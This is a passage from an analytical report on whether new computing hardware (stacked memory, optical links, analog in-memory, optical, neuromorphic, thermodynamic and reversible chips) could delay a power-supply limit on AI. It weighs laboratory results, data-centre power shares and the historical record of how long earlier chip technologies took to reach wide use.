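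GPUs brought a one-off efficiency gain over CPUs of about threefold on paper, and their efficiency then grew somewhat faster than the CPU trend. The faster growth has little effect in the illustration. Replacing 31% a year with 40% moves the date by only about three months, because compute is growing much faster than either.

A hardware shift can delay the limit only if adoption is fast enough. In the illustration, the limit would come after 5.1 years if the doubling trend began after one year, and after 4.1 years if it began after two. A trend that began after three years would be too late to delay the limit, though it would still let operators do more computing with the power they had. A lag of nine years, like that of GPUs, is much longer than the time left in most forecasts of the power-supply limit.

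Neither kind of efficiency gain saves electricity if rebound is complete. A tenfold gain saves nothing if it leads people to run ten times as much computing, and the doubling trend saves nothing if compute then grows fourfold a year. The growth of computing on GPU servers is consistent with a large rebound, but nobody can observe how much AI people would have run if GPUs had never become available.

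An architecture shift would make chips reach the CMOS floor sooner, even though it delays the power-supply limit. Better organised chips use the same transistors, so the floor stays where it is and the chips get closer to it. A sudden tenfold gain of this kind would cut the remaining room for improvement from 200-fold to 20-fold. With efficiency growing 40% a year, chips would then reach the floor in about nine years instead of 16. The same gain would delay the power-supply limit by 3.3 years. Only a device shift, which changes the physical basis of computing, could move the floor itself.

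### How far the GPU case carries over

People remember GPUs because they succeeded, but the choice was much less obvious in 2008. Roadrunner also relied on a chip with gaming origins, a version of the Cell processor from Sony's PlayStation 3, and that line soon ended. In 2006 Google discussed reprogrammable chips alongside GPUs and custom designs, and Kogge's panel considered superconducting logic. Someone who predicted in 2008 that a new architecture would make AI far more efficient would have been right, but could easily have named the wrong one.

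The shift was also unusually cheap because gamers had already paid for the development of graphics chips, and contract manufacturers were already making them by the million. Raina and colleagues and the creators of AlexNet needed only cards that anyone could buy. When neural networks took off, Nvidia could add features for them to a product that was already selling. Companies developing new hardware without an existing market would have to recover their development costs from AI customers from the start.

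GPUs also used the same transistors, factories and software tools as other chips, so they benefited from every improvement in manufacturing. The TPU relied on this same existing technology to go from design to use in 15 months. A technology that needs new materials or new factories could not spread so fast, so nine years is a short estimate for a device shift.

The gains will be harder to repeat, too. Kogge and Dally looked at the next thousandfold step, a machine that does 10^21 operations a second on 64-bit numbers. They expect the energy needed for the arithmetic in each operation to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3 at best, so the arithmetic alone would draw 2–3 GW. They consider such a machine infeasible and look instead to specialised chips, shorter numbers and less movement of data, where the gains depend on the problem. One accelerator for analysing genetic data achieved a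 15,000-fold gain.

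## Laboratory results for possible successors to today's chips

Many technologies could replace today's GPUs, and their developers often promise to cut energy use a hundredfold or more. The savings measured so far are much smaller. Most of the large figures come from simulations or cover only one part of a machine.

The table lists seven candidates in rough order of how close they are to wide use.

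| Technology | How it saves energy | Type of shift | Below the CMOS floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stacked on logic | Data travels a shorter distance | Architecture | No |
| Optical links | Light carries data between chips | Architecture | No |
| Analog in-memory computing | Memory cells do the multiplying | Device | Possibly |
| Optical computing | Light does the multiplying | Device | Possibly |
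| Neuromorphic chips | Circuits work only when a signal arrives | Architecture, if digital | No |
| Thermodynamic chips | Electrical noise supplies random numbers | Device | Possibly, for some tasks |
| Adiabatic reversible logic | Circuits reuse the energy of each switch | Device | Yes, in theory |

Optical links count as an architecture shift because transistors still do the arithmetic. Thermodynamic and reversible chips can also use ordinary CMOS transistors, but they count as device shifts because they compute on a different physical principle from the one that sets the energy floor.

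### Where a data centre's power goes

An efficient new chip saves power only in the part of the data centre that it replaces. In December 2025 Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a breakdown for a leading AI data centre at full load:

| Part of the data centre | Share of power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Rest of the servers (CPUs, storage, links inside the server) | 22% |
| Network switches and management machines | 9% |
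| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 29% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The GPU share comes from Nvidia's rated power, which normally covers the memory packaged beside the processor as well as the arithmetic. If a new device replaces a share s of the site's power and uses k times less energy for the same work, then:

saving = s × (1 − 1/k)

A GPU ten times as efficient would cut the site's electricity use by 0.41 × 0.9, or about 37%. It would also produce less heat and so need less cooling. If cooling and power losses shrank in proportion to the computing equipment's power, the saving would rise to about 52%. Even a GPU that used no electricity would save only 41–57%. In the earlier illustration, where power doubles yearly, the tenfold more efficient GPU would delay the limit by 8 to 13 months, compared with 3.3 years if the whole site became ten times as efficient.

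Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives GPUs a larger share, 50–60% in the largest cloud data centres. Much of the difference may come from cooling. If the breakdown above used the average PUE of 1.145 that Smith and colleagues estimate for American AI facilities, instead of Epoch AI's 1.4, the GPU share would be 50%. A GPU ten times as efficient would then save 45% of the facility's electricity, before any reduction in cooling.

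Many new devices replace only the multiplications inside the GPU. If multiplications use half of the GPU's power, a device that did them with a hundredth of the energy would save about 20% of the site's power, or 28% if the site also needed less cooling.

### Stacked memory and optical links

Reading a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, partly because the signal has to charge long wires. GPUs already shorten these wires by using stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and the next step is to put memory directly on top of it. This is difficult because the processor heats the memory above it, and warm memory loses its data faster.

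NorthPole, an IBM chip that keeps its memory next to its arithmetic units on a single layer, is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on image-recognition tasks, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The networks used for those tasks fit in the chip's own memory, but leading language models are too large to do so. For a large model, the saving depends on how much of the GPU's power goes into memory traffic. If memory traffic took 30% of that power and stacking memory cut it fivefold, the site would use 10–14% less power.

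Optical links use less energy than copper over long distances because light travels through a glass-like channel with little loss. The laser, the modulator that writes data onto the light, and the detector need about the same energy at any link length, so light replaces copper on long links first.

Lightmatter has raised $850 million to develop an optical processor and an optical link, but nearly all its recent products are links. Its Passage M1000, announced in 2025, sits underneath the chips in a package and carries 114 trillion bits a second. Ayar Labs, backed by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, makes optical connections for chips. Celestial AI aims to connect processors to distant memory.

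The Passage figure gives speed but not energy use. At 5 picojoules per bit, the energy needed to read external memory, moving 114 trillion bits a second would take 570 watts, almost as much as an H100 draws. Optical links will save a useful amount of power only if they use well under 5 picojoules per bit, including their lasers. The saving is also limited because, in the breakdown above, eliminating all the power used by network switches and management machines would save only 9% of the site's power, or 12% counting the reduced cooling. The links' speed may matter more, because chips draw power while they wait for data.

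### Analog in-memory computing

Analog in-memory chips avoid moving a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *ROMER* (2026) describes the usual design, a grid of memory cells that store each weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell does one multiplication, and the currents add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore multiplies a whole table of weights by a list of inputs in one step.

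Noise and small differences between cells limit precision. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) favours a variant that adds up electric charge on metal capacitors, which factories can make nearly identical. In earlier tests of such chips, measured outputs closely matched simulations, so designers can check a model's accuracy in software before building a chip.

The larger problem is that on-chip arrays are too small to hold a modern language model. The chip has to keep loading weights from outside memory, which is the traffic this design was supposed to remove. The multiplications still use less energy, but most of the saving in data movement disappears.

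One way to fit more weights is to bond flash memory, the kind in phones, onto the computing circuits. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a DARPA-funded project, reports 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100, would hold 3.8 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 260 of these chips, and more in practice because part of each chip has to do other work. That is a lot of silicon, but large AI companies already run models across many GPUs.

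Energy figures in this field often cover one small block of memory and its circuits, called a macro. *3D-NAND-CIM* cites a digital in-memory macro rated at 444 trillion operations per joule, over 300 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency. The macro holds one megabit, enough for about 130,000 8-bit weights. Its number format is adjustable from 1 to 8 bits, and the highest ratings for such designs usually come from the shortest format. The rating shows that multiplication can take very little energy, but it isn't enough to infer the power use of a complete system.

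### The cost of converting signals

Analog and optical processors work with continuous signals, while the rest of the computer uses digital numbers. Converters have to translate in both directions. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model their power as:

converter power = constant × 2^b × f

Here b is the number of bits and f is the number of conversions per second. Each extra bit doubles the power, so 8-bit conversion takes 16 times as much power as 4-bit conversion. Analog hardware therefore gains more from short number formats than digital chips do.

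A processor can spread this cost over many multiplications. An N-by-N grid does N² multiplications in a step and needs N conversions for its inputs and N for its outputs. If converters also set the weights, each weight needs a conversion too, which the processor shares over the R steps in which it uses the same weights. That gives:

conversions per multiplication = 2/N + 1/R

If each conversion uses 1 picojoule, a round number for illustration, a 256-by-256 grid with fixed weights uses 0.008 picojoules on conversion per multiplication, and an 8-by-8 grid uses 0.25. If the weights change at every step, even the large grid uses slightly more than 1 picojoule on conversion per multiplication, which is more than the 0.7 picojoules an H100 uses for an entire operation.

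Today's language models rely on attention, a step that compares each word with the words before it by multiplying two tables of numbers. Both tables depend on the user's text, so the processor can't load either in advance.

### Optical computing

An optical processor multiplies by passing light through components that each reduce its strength by a set fraction, and it adds by collecting several beams at a detector. Once the light has entered the grid of components, the calculation itself needs almost no energy. The processor uses energy mainly at the edges of the grid, so its energy use grows with the number of inputs, while the number of multiplications grows with the square of that number.

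The complete processors built so far are roughly level with GPUs:

| Processor | Size of the optical grid | Task | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | Four of 128 × 128 | Classifying images and text, playing Atari games | 0.84 |
| Hua and colleagues, 2025 | 64 × 64 | Optimisation problems | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 16 × 16 | Classifying small images | 500 (projected) |
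| Nvidia H100, for comparison | none | AI in general | 1.4 at 16 bits, 2.8 at 8 bits |

Lightmatter's optical processor is the most complete demonstration. According to the review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), it does 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 watts for its electronics, which include digital control chips stacked with the optical ones. It correctly classified 83.2% of film reviews and 86.4% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard test on which digital networks have exceeded 95% for years. Its efficiency is about 60% of the H100's 16-bit rating. A table in the review lists the speed of 65.5 as the efficiency, which overstates the efficiency by a factor of 78.

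Microsoft's figure of 500 is a projection. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built from 16 tiny lamps, a light modulator that stores the weights, and 16 detectors. The signal loops through optics and analog electronics until it settles, with no conversion to digital along the way, which addresses the converter problem directly. On test images of handwritten digits and clothing, the machine gave the same answer as its software simulation in 99.8% of cases.

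The machine is tiny, however, and digital layers did most of the arithmetic. One layer with 12,544 weights prepared each image for the machine's 256 weights, and another with 160 read out the answer. The loop took about nine rounds to settle, so the optics did around 2,300 multiplications and the digital layers 12,700. Even if the optics had used no energy, they would have saved the energy for only about 15% of the multiplications. The loop would do a much larger share in a bigger model, but the projected 500 depends on building that bigger machine. The signal settled within 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers read it for 6.4 microseconds, about 36 times as long, to reduce noise.

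Other optical machines are also small. The one that Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* has a grid with nine inputs and three outputs. It fits into a standard rack unit and connects to PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use.

Comparisons with GPUs can mislead. *Seamless optical cloud computing across edge-metro network for generative AI* reports 0.119 watts per trillion operations a second for an optical unit and 20.6 watts for Nvidia's H200, a 174-fold difference. The optical figure covers only the computing units and excludes the lasers, which are at the user's end of the network. The H200 figure corresponds to its speed on 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses. At 16 bits, the H200 needs about 0.7 watts per trillion operations a second, and the difference shrinks to about sixfold.

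Zhu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by simulating whole systems, including lasers, converters and memory. They tested small optical cores with 8-bit numbers on two tasks of about two million multiplications each, one with fixed weights and one from attention. Turning electrical signals into light used more energy than the lasers or data movement did. The oldest type of core, a mesh of interferometers, could not do attention because it needs a mathematical decomposition of every new table. For a table of only 12 by 12, this takes a CPU about 1.5 milliseconds, long enough for the optical core to do 7.5 million steps.

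Another type represents numbers by the brightness of light, which cannot be negative, so it needs up to four multiplications to do the work of one. The best design in the simulation, a crossbar that can change both tables quickly, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. This is the strongest evidence that optical computing could beat GPUs on language models, but Zhu also led the design of that crossbar, and the group wrote the simulator.

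### Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Their artificial neurons send a short pulse only when their input reaches a threshold, and circuits that receive no pulses use little power. The largest system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips and has been at Sandia National Laboratories since 2024, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The number of neurons is a poor guide to useful work and does not measure energy savings. The approach suits sensors whose signals rarely change, but language models leave few circuits idle because they multiply dense tables in which most numbers matter.

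Thermodynamic chips, also called probabilistic chips, use electrical noise to make random choices. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress noise and then more energy to calculate random numbers. Some AI models, such as those that generate images by gradually removing noise from a random picture, need many random numbers.

The best-known result is a 10,000-fold energy saving, which the start-up Extropic estimated for a design of its own. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, propose a grid of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. Each cell updates itself at random, with a probability that depends on its neighbours, until the grid as a whole forms a likely picture. A chain of such grids removes the noise in steps. They estimate the energy per picture as:

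E = T × K × L² × E_cell

The energy needed to make a picture is T × K × L² × E_cell, where T is the number of steps, K is the number of rounds of updates in each step, L² is the number of cells and E_cell is the energy of updating one cell once. With 8 steps, 250 rounds, a grid of 70 by 70 cells and 2 femtojoules per update, a picture takes about 20 billionths of a joule.

The researchers built and measured only the circuit that produces the random bits. They estimated the other parts of E_cell from physical models and simulated the grid on GPUs. The test images were tiny pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, in pure black and white. The comparison favored the GPU, because it calculated the GPU's energy use from its best rated efficiency. The 10,000-fold saving is therefore a plausible estimate for a very easy task.

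Scaling up is uncertain because adding more cells without more connections between them sometimes made the pictures worse, and more connections need more wiring. Jelinčič and colleagues expect practical systems to combine thermodynamic chips with ordinary neural networks. In a first attempt with colour photographs, the combination needed a neural network only a tenth the size of a conventional system's. That cuts energy use roughly tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, because the remaining neural network uses most of the energy. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which a GPU runs the neural network at each step and the probabilistic computer does only the random part.

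*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) presents Extropic's 10,000-fold estimate as a saving already achieved in fabricated hardware, and adds a theoretical ten-million-fold gain of its own. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes an existing machine with 20 times as many random cells as Extropic's largest simulated model. Kerem Çamsarı, who leads the project, considers it an open question whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed, even on the tasks that suit it.

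### Reversible logic

Reversible logic avoids the Landauer limit by keeping the information that ordinary logic erases. A reversible AND gate, for example, passes on its two inputs along with its output. These extra outputs pile up, and Landauer gave up on the idea because he concluded that they would fill the memory.

*How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how Charles Bennett of IBM found a way in 1973 to compute without erasing intermediate results. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their known starting values. This takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, but Bennett later found ways to save much of the extra time by using a little more memory.

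Avoiding erasure alone would save almost nothing in today's chips, which lose most of their energy in charging and discharging wires and transistors. A conventional circuit connects a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage V and turns half of the energy it draws into heat, then wastes the other half when it discharges the wire. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later takes the charge back. If R is the resistance of the path, C the capacitance of the wire and T the duration of a slow rise, then:

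heat per charge ≈ (RC ÷ T) × C × V²

Moving a charge over twice the time halves the heat. A circuit needs a path to recover that charge without loss, and *RENESIS* (2026) explains that no such path exists unless the circuit undoes the calculation that put the charge there.

Reversible chips save energy by running slowly, and they take up more area. A chip at half speed uses half the energy per operation, so it draws a quarter of the power, and an operator needs two of them to do the same work. At a tenth of normal speed, ten chips would do the work of one with a tenth of the electricity. At the H100's price, an operator would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 of electricity over five years. Reversible chips also need extra wires and circuits for the backward steps. Hannah Earley, who worked out the relation between speed and heat and co-founded the London company Vaire Computing,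 points out that cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves space and wiring. The chips would still have to be far cheaper than GPUs for the electricity savings to cover the cost of buying more of them.

Vaire has built the most advanced demonstration, a test chip called Ice River. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a conventional circuit doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip includes its own resonator, the circuit that raises and lowers the voltage and recovers the charge. Earlier laboratory circuits often left out the power supply, which can waste all the energy the logic saves.

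The logic on Ice River consists of simple adders and shift registers, made in a 22-nanometre process that is several generations old, as Clarke reported before the test in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Simulations had predicted an energy saving of 50%. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the measured results at 500 megahertz as factors of 1.77 for a plain bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The adder's factor corresponds to a saving of 29%, which agrees with the figure in Science News. TSMC gets about the same saving from one new manufacturing generation, but the test does show that the principle works on a real chip with its power supply included.

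Vaire is aiming for much larger gains, with FirstPrinciples reporting theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain and a plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. If slowing down were the only way to raise the gain from 1.41 to 4,000, Ice River's adder would have to run about 2,800 times slower, at less than 0.2 megahertz. Better circuits could provide part of the gain. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a different circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. Kinetic inductors normally need superconducting materials, though, and the 29/30 figure excludes the energy used for refrigeration. Frank, who works at Vaire, has suggested that reversible computing could dominate the computing market by the end of the century, long after the company's target date for a competitive chip.

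### Software, factories and today's models

Language models suit GPUs because researchers developed them on GPUs. Jelinčič and colleagues argue that AI would have evolved differently on other hardware, perhaps more efficiently. The close fit between models and GPUs also makes new devices harder to introduce. Microsoft's optical computer and Extropic's design save the most energy on types of model that few companies use, so someone would first have to show that those models can match today's best ones. Stacked memory and optical links have an advantage because they work with existing models.

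Reversible chips could in principle run existing models too. Vaire plans to hide the reversible steps inside the chip, so programmers would see a conventional processor. Designing such chips is difficult because engineers lack the automatic tools they use for ordinary logic, and much of Ice River was designed partly by hand. *RENESIS* addresses this with software that turns an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one. Zhu and colleagues want similar tools for chips that combine optics and electronics.

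The candidates also differ in how easily they can be manufactured. Extropic chose an all-transistor design because magnetic components, an earlier source of random bits, do not yet fit well into commercial chip production. Ice River also uses established processes, as do Lightmatter's control chips. Optical components remain much larger than transistors because the wavelength of light limits how small they can be. Designers compensate by sending many colours of light through the same component, but each colour needs its own signal.

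Nearly all of the AI demonstrations also run already-trained models and leave training to digital computers. Training constantly rewrites the weights, which can wear out some analog memory cells. If inference takes a third of AI's power, as Epoch AI and EPRI estimate, an inference-only chip ten times as efficient as today's would cut the power use of AI data centres by about 12%, or 17% if cooling needs also fell. The saving would be larger if the IEA is right that inference already uses most of AI's power.

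## How often new computing hardware has arrived in time

Many laboratory devices have outperformed the chips of their day, but most never came into wide use, and those that did usually took more than a decade. This record gives a base rate for judging today's optical, analog, thermodynamic and reversible chips.

### Ten earlier candidates

The dates below are approximate, and the lag runs from the first demonstration to wide use.

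| Technology | First shown | Wide use | Lag in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for neural networks | 2009 | 2018 | 9 | Replaced CPUs for most AI work |
| Transistors | 1947 | 1960 | 13 | Replaced vacuum tubes |
| CMOS | 1963 | 1985 | 22 | Replaced bipolar transistors |
| FinFETs | 1989 | 2015 | 26 | Replaced flat transistors in leading chips |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 1986 | 2020 | 34 | Prints the finest layers of leading chips |
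| Electron-beam lithography | 1960 | never | – | Niche: makes the templates for other printers |
| Josephson-junction computers | 1966 | never | – | IBM gave up in 1983 |
| X-ray lithography | 1972 | never | – | Chipmakers abandoned it |
| Gallium arsenide logic | 1974 | never | – | Niche: radio chips |
| Optical computing | 1980s | never | – | Light carries data but rarely computes |

Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon. It matters for energy because smaller transistors have been the most dependable source of efficiency gains.

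The change from bipolar transistors to CMOS is the closest precedent for an energy limit that forced a change of device. Bipolar transistors were fast but drew current all the time, and by about 1990 the largest mainframes gave off so much heat that they needed water cooling. CMOS used far less power, and IBM moved its mainframes to it in the mid-1990s, though the new machines needed several years to match the speed of the old ones. CMOS was ready in time because it had improved for two decades in watches, calculators and then microprocessors. None of today's candidates has a market of that size in which to improve.

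These projects failed because silicon kept improving while developers worked on its replacement. IBM worked on Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches that work only near absolute zero. By the time it stopped, silicon had improved so much that the expected advantage no longer justified the trouble. Seymour Cray built a supercomputer, the Cray-3, from gallium arsenide, in which electrons move faster than in silicon. His company delivered one machine in 1993 and went bankrupt two years later.

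A successor to the GPU faces the same problem. If GPUs become 40% more efficient each year, a device with a tenfold lead today loses it in about seven years unless the device improves too. To be ten times as efficient as the GPUs on sale nine years from now, a device would have to be about 200 times as efficient as today's GPUs.

Fabian Pease concluded from the history of lithography that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. Even a tenfold advantage may not be enough. In 1960, electron beams drew lines under 100 nanometres wide, at least a hundred times finer than optical printing could manage, but they did not displace it. A narrow beam draws slowly, as SemiWiki explains, so electron beams could not print enough chips. A large lead on one measure, such as energy per multiplication, is therefore weak evidence that a new device will displace existing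 hardware.

### Predicted limits that moved

The old technology has often outlived the limit that was supposed to end it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied optical lithography, which industry experts had expected to become obsolete since 1977. Their forecast came from a standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

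Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the manufacturing process, including the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. In 1977 the experts assumed a k of 1, a shortest usable wavelength of 240 nanometres and a largest aperture of 0.167, which gave a limit of about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

The figure for the aperture came from a requirement on depth of focus, the error in height that a printer can tolerate at the silicon surface. A larger aperture reduces the depth of focus, and chipmakers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature. With the constants of the time, the ratio of depth of focus to feature size was 0.5 divided by the aperture, so a ratio of three allowed an aperture of only 0.167.

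Every assumption except the one about wavelength then proved too pessimistic. Nikon and Canon built much larger lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a margin equal to the feature size, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better coatings and process control reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research. By 1994 the expected limit was 0.2 microns, a seventh of the original figure, and experts thought optical printing would lose its place at the leading edge within three or four years.

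They were wrong again, because chipmakers later moved to a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the silicon, which raised the aperture to 1.35. With k at about 0.28, the formula gives a smallest feature of 0.04 microns. Resor describes an industry plan based on optical printing ending at 0.13 microns, with four possible successors for the next step. Only EUV reached mass production, about two decades later and for much smaller features.

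These improvements also raised the standard for the successors. The first X-ray printers aimed at features of 1–1.5 microns. By the time Henderson wrote, they had to reach 0.1 microns to be worth buying, and IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on them. Electron beams even helped optical printing, the incumbent, because makers of its templates adopted them to draw the templates more accurately, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*.

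The lithography forecasts failed because experts put the wrong values into the Rayleigh formula, which was itself correct. The CMOS floor also combines a physical law with values that can change: thermal noise sets a firm minimum energy for a reliable switch, while supply voltage, wire length and the number of switches per operation depend on engineering. The history of lithography is therefore a modest reason to trust the 200-fold estimate of remaining room more than the 25-fold figure based on industry roadmaps. The reason is only modest because Henderson chose a technology that had outlived its forecasts, and some obstacles do hold, as the end of Dennard scaling showed.

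Other industries show a similar pattern. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, which found that individual components often improved dramatically after their makers thought they were near a limit. Christensen also noticed that predicting a limit could make the prediction come true, because a company that believed it moved its money to a rival technology.

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that technologies mostly improved in irregular steps, with long waits between them. Many forecasters instead assume an S-shaped curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Sood, Tellis and two colleagues later turned the 2005 finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies, and found that Moore's Law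 did not generalise across markets.

When a technology improves in jumps, it is hard to tell whether a trend has ended. One that improves fourfold every four years averages 41% a year, but someone who watches it for three years may see no progress. The V100's tensor cores gave GPUs a jump of this kind. A few slow years after such a jump are weak evidence that GPUs have reached a plateau, and the jump was weak evidence that the trend had sped up.

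### The optimistic reading

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has made the best-known case that new hardware will arrive when it is needed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, spanning five "paradigms": mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one approach reached its limits, another took over and growth continued. Growth also sped up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to one every year by 2001.

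The pattern holds for the period it covers. In Koomey's data, energy efficiency also grew steadily through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. Kurzweil attributed the succession to research pressure, which builds as a technology approaches its limits.

But five paradigms give only four handovers, all before 1970, and the boundaries between paradigms are partly a matter of choice. Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as a new paradigm although they are made of transistors, and he leaves out the change from bipolar to CMOS, which mattered more for energy. Anyone looking back at a smooth curve can always divide it into stages that seem to have arrived on time.

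Research pressure makes a successor more likely but doesn't determine when it will arrive. The end of Dennard scaling is the best test of this, because the whole chip industry wanted a switch that could run at lower voltage. Two decades later, no such switch is in wide use.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019 at the latest, with transistor features only a few atoms wide. On Edge, a science website, Kurzweil named three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth paradigm and expected it before then. Neither forecast came true. Chipmakers are still shrinking silicon transistors, whose gates remain tens of nanometres apart, and no data centre runs on molecular computers.

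Growth has also been uneven. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites official US price data in which the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors improved 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Annual improvement on a common speed test fell less sharply, from 52% to 22% after 2005.

GPUs restored fast growth for AI, but they use the same CMOS transistors as other chips, not the molecular hardware Kurzweil described as the sixth paradigm. If any faster hardware counts as a new paradigm, his claim can't be proved wrong and doesn't help predict when a shift will happen.

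### Lock-in

Thompson and Spanuth explain why buyers may stay with an old type of chip even when a better one exists. A specialised chip starts with a lead, but its buyers must cover its design cost, and general-purpose chips keep catching up. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could get a series of improving general-purpose ones. The specialised chip is the better purchase if:

speed advantage ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

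Here r is the logarithm of the general-purpose chip's yearly growth factor, and T is the number of years for which the same money would pay for general-purpose chips. T rises as the number of specialised chips falls, because fewer buyers share the design cost. With a design cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip and a new general-purpose chip every four years, the formula gives the number of specialised chips that makers must sell to break even. The middle column applies it to a rival that improves as fast as AI chips:

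| Speed advantage | Rival improves 8% a year | 40% a year | 48% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 15,000 | 70,000 | 83,000 |
| 10 times | 27,000 | 137,000 | 167,000 |
| 2 times | 81,000 | 690,000 | 1,000,000 |

Thompson and Spanuth used the model to explain why specialised chips spread once general-purpose chips began improving more slowly. The model also implies that rapid improvement in GPUs makes it harder for a successor to replace them. A new chip with a tenfold advantage needs five times as many sales if its rival improves 40% a year than if its rival improves 8% a year.

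The smallest volumes in the table are too optimistic. At 27,000 chips, T is 46 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long.

For AI, volume is a minor obstacle if existing factories can make the new chip, because Smith and colleagues count over seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. It is a serious one if the device needs its own factory, which Thompson and Spanuth priced at about $7 billion. With that fixed cost and a rival that improves 40% a year, a tenfold advantage pays off only after 32 million chips if each costs $50 to make, or 1.6 million if each costs $1,000. Few companies could try to build such a factory. The number of manufacturers with leading-edge factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s, and one of those four later dropped out.

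Rewriting software adds to the cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 per line of code, or about $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. This cost discourages moves both to GPUs and away from them, so the software companies have already written for GPUs now makes GPUs harder to replace. Difficult programming also contributed to the failure of the PlayStation 3's Cell processor.

Available hardware also influences which ideas researchers pursue. AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware, regardless of its merits. Researchers had most of the algorithms needed for neural networks by 1989, but the algorithms weren't practical until GPUs arrived some two decades later.

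Neural networks are now the established approach. In a post for SIGARCH, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a loop in which chips favour matrix multiplication, algorithms that rely on it dominate, and companies build chips even more specialised for those algorithms. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an approach this may be holding back. Text diffusion models refine a whole passage at once instead of adding one word at a time, and they may lack efficient hardware because designers optimise for the Transformer, today's leading type of model.

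Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing view, that matrix multiplication won on merit because neural networks kept improving as they grew. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody knows how well the rejected ideas would have performed on hardware built for them.

### Whether AI speeds up hardware research

AI could speed up the arrival of new hardware, and Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using it to search for chips and algorithms that work well together. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a simpler version of a circuit for an upcoming TPU. In 2023 the company's GNoME system predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable.

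These results concern the early steps of a long process. AlphaEvolve improved an existing kind of chip, and a predicted crystal is still far from being a working transistor. A new device also needs test chips, production equipment, reliability data and a factory, which take time even after the design is finished. Suppose a device would normally need 12 years of research before its first product and four more years to come into wide use. If AI halved the research time, the total would fall from 16 years to ten.

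AI will also help the incumbents. If it raised GPUs' efficiency growth from 40% to 55% a year, a newcomer's tenfold efficiency lead would last about five years instead of seven. The clearest benefit to a newcomer may be cheaper software. If AI tools cut the cost of rewriting code to a tenth, moving a program the size of Microsoft Office would cost $50 million, and the cost of moving software would mostly stop protecting GPUs. So far there is more reason to widen the range of possible lags than to shift its middle.

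### The chance per year

A forecast needs an estimate of how often someone demonstrates a successor, meaning a device on a new physical basis that later goes into wide use. The table has only two, transistors in 1947 and CMOS in 1963. A device first shown after about 2006 may still go into wide use, so the count covers only the sixty years up to then. Two successes in sixty years is a rate of 3.3% a year. With so few events, a standard 90% range runs from 0.6% to about 10% a year.

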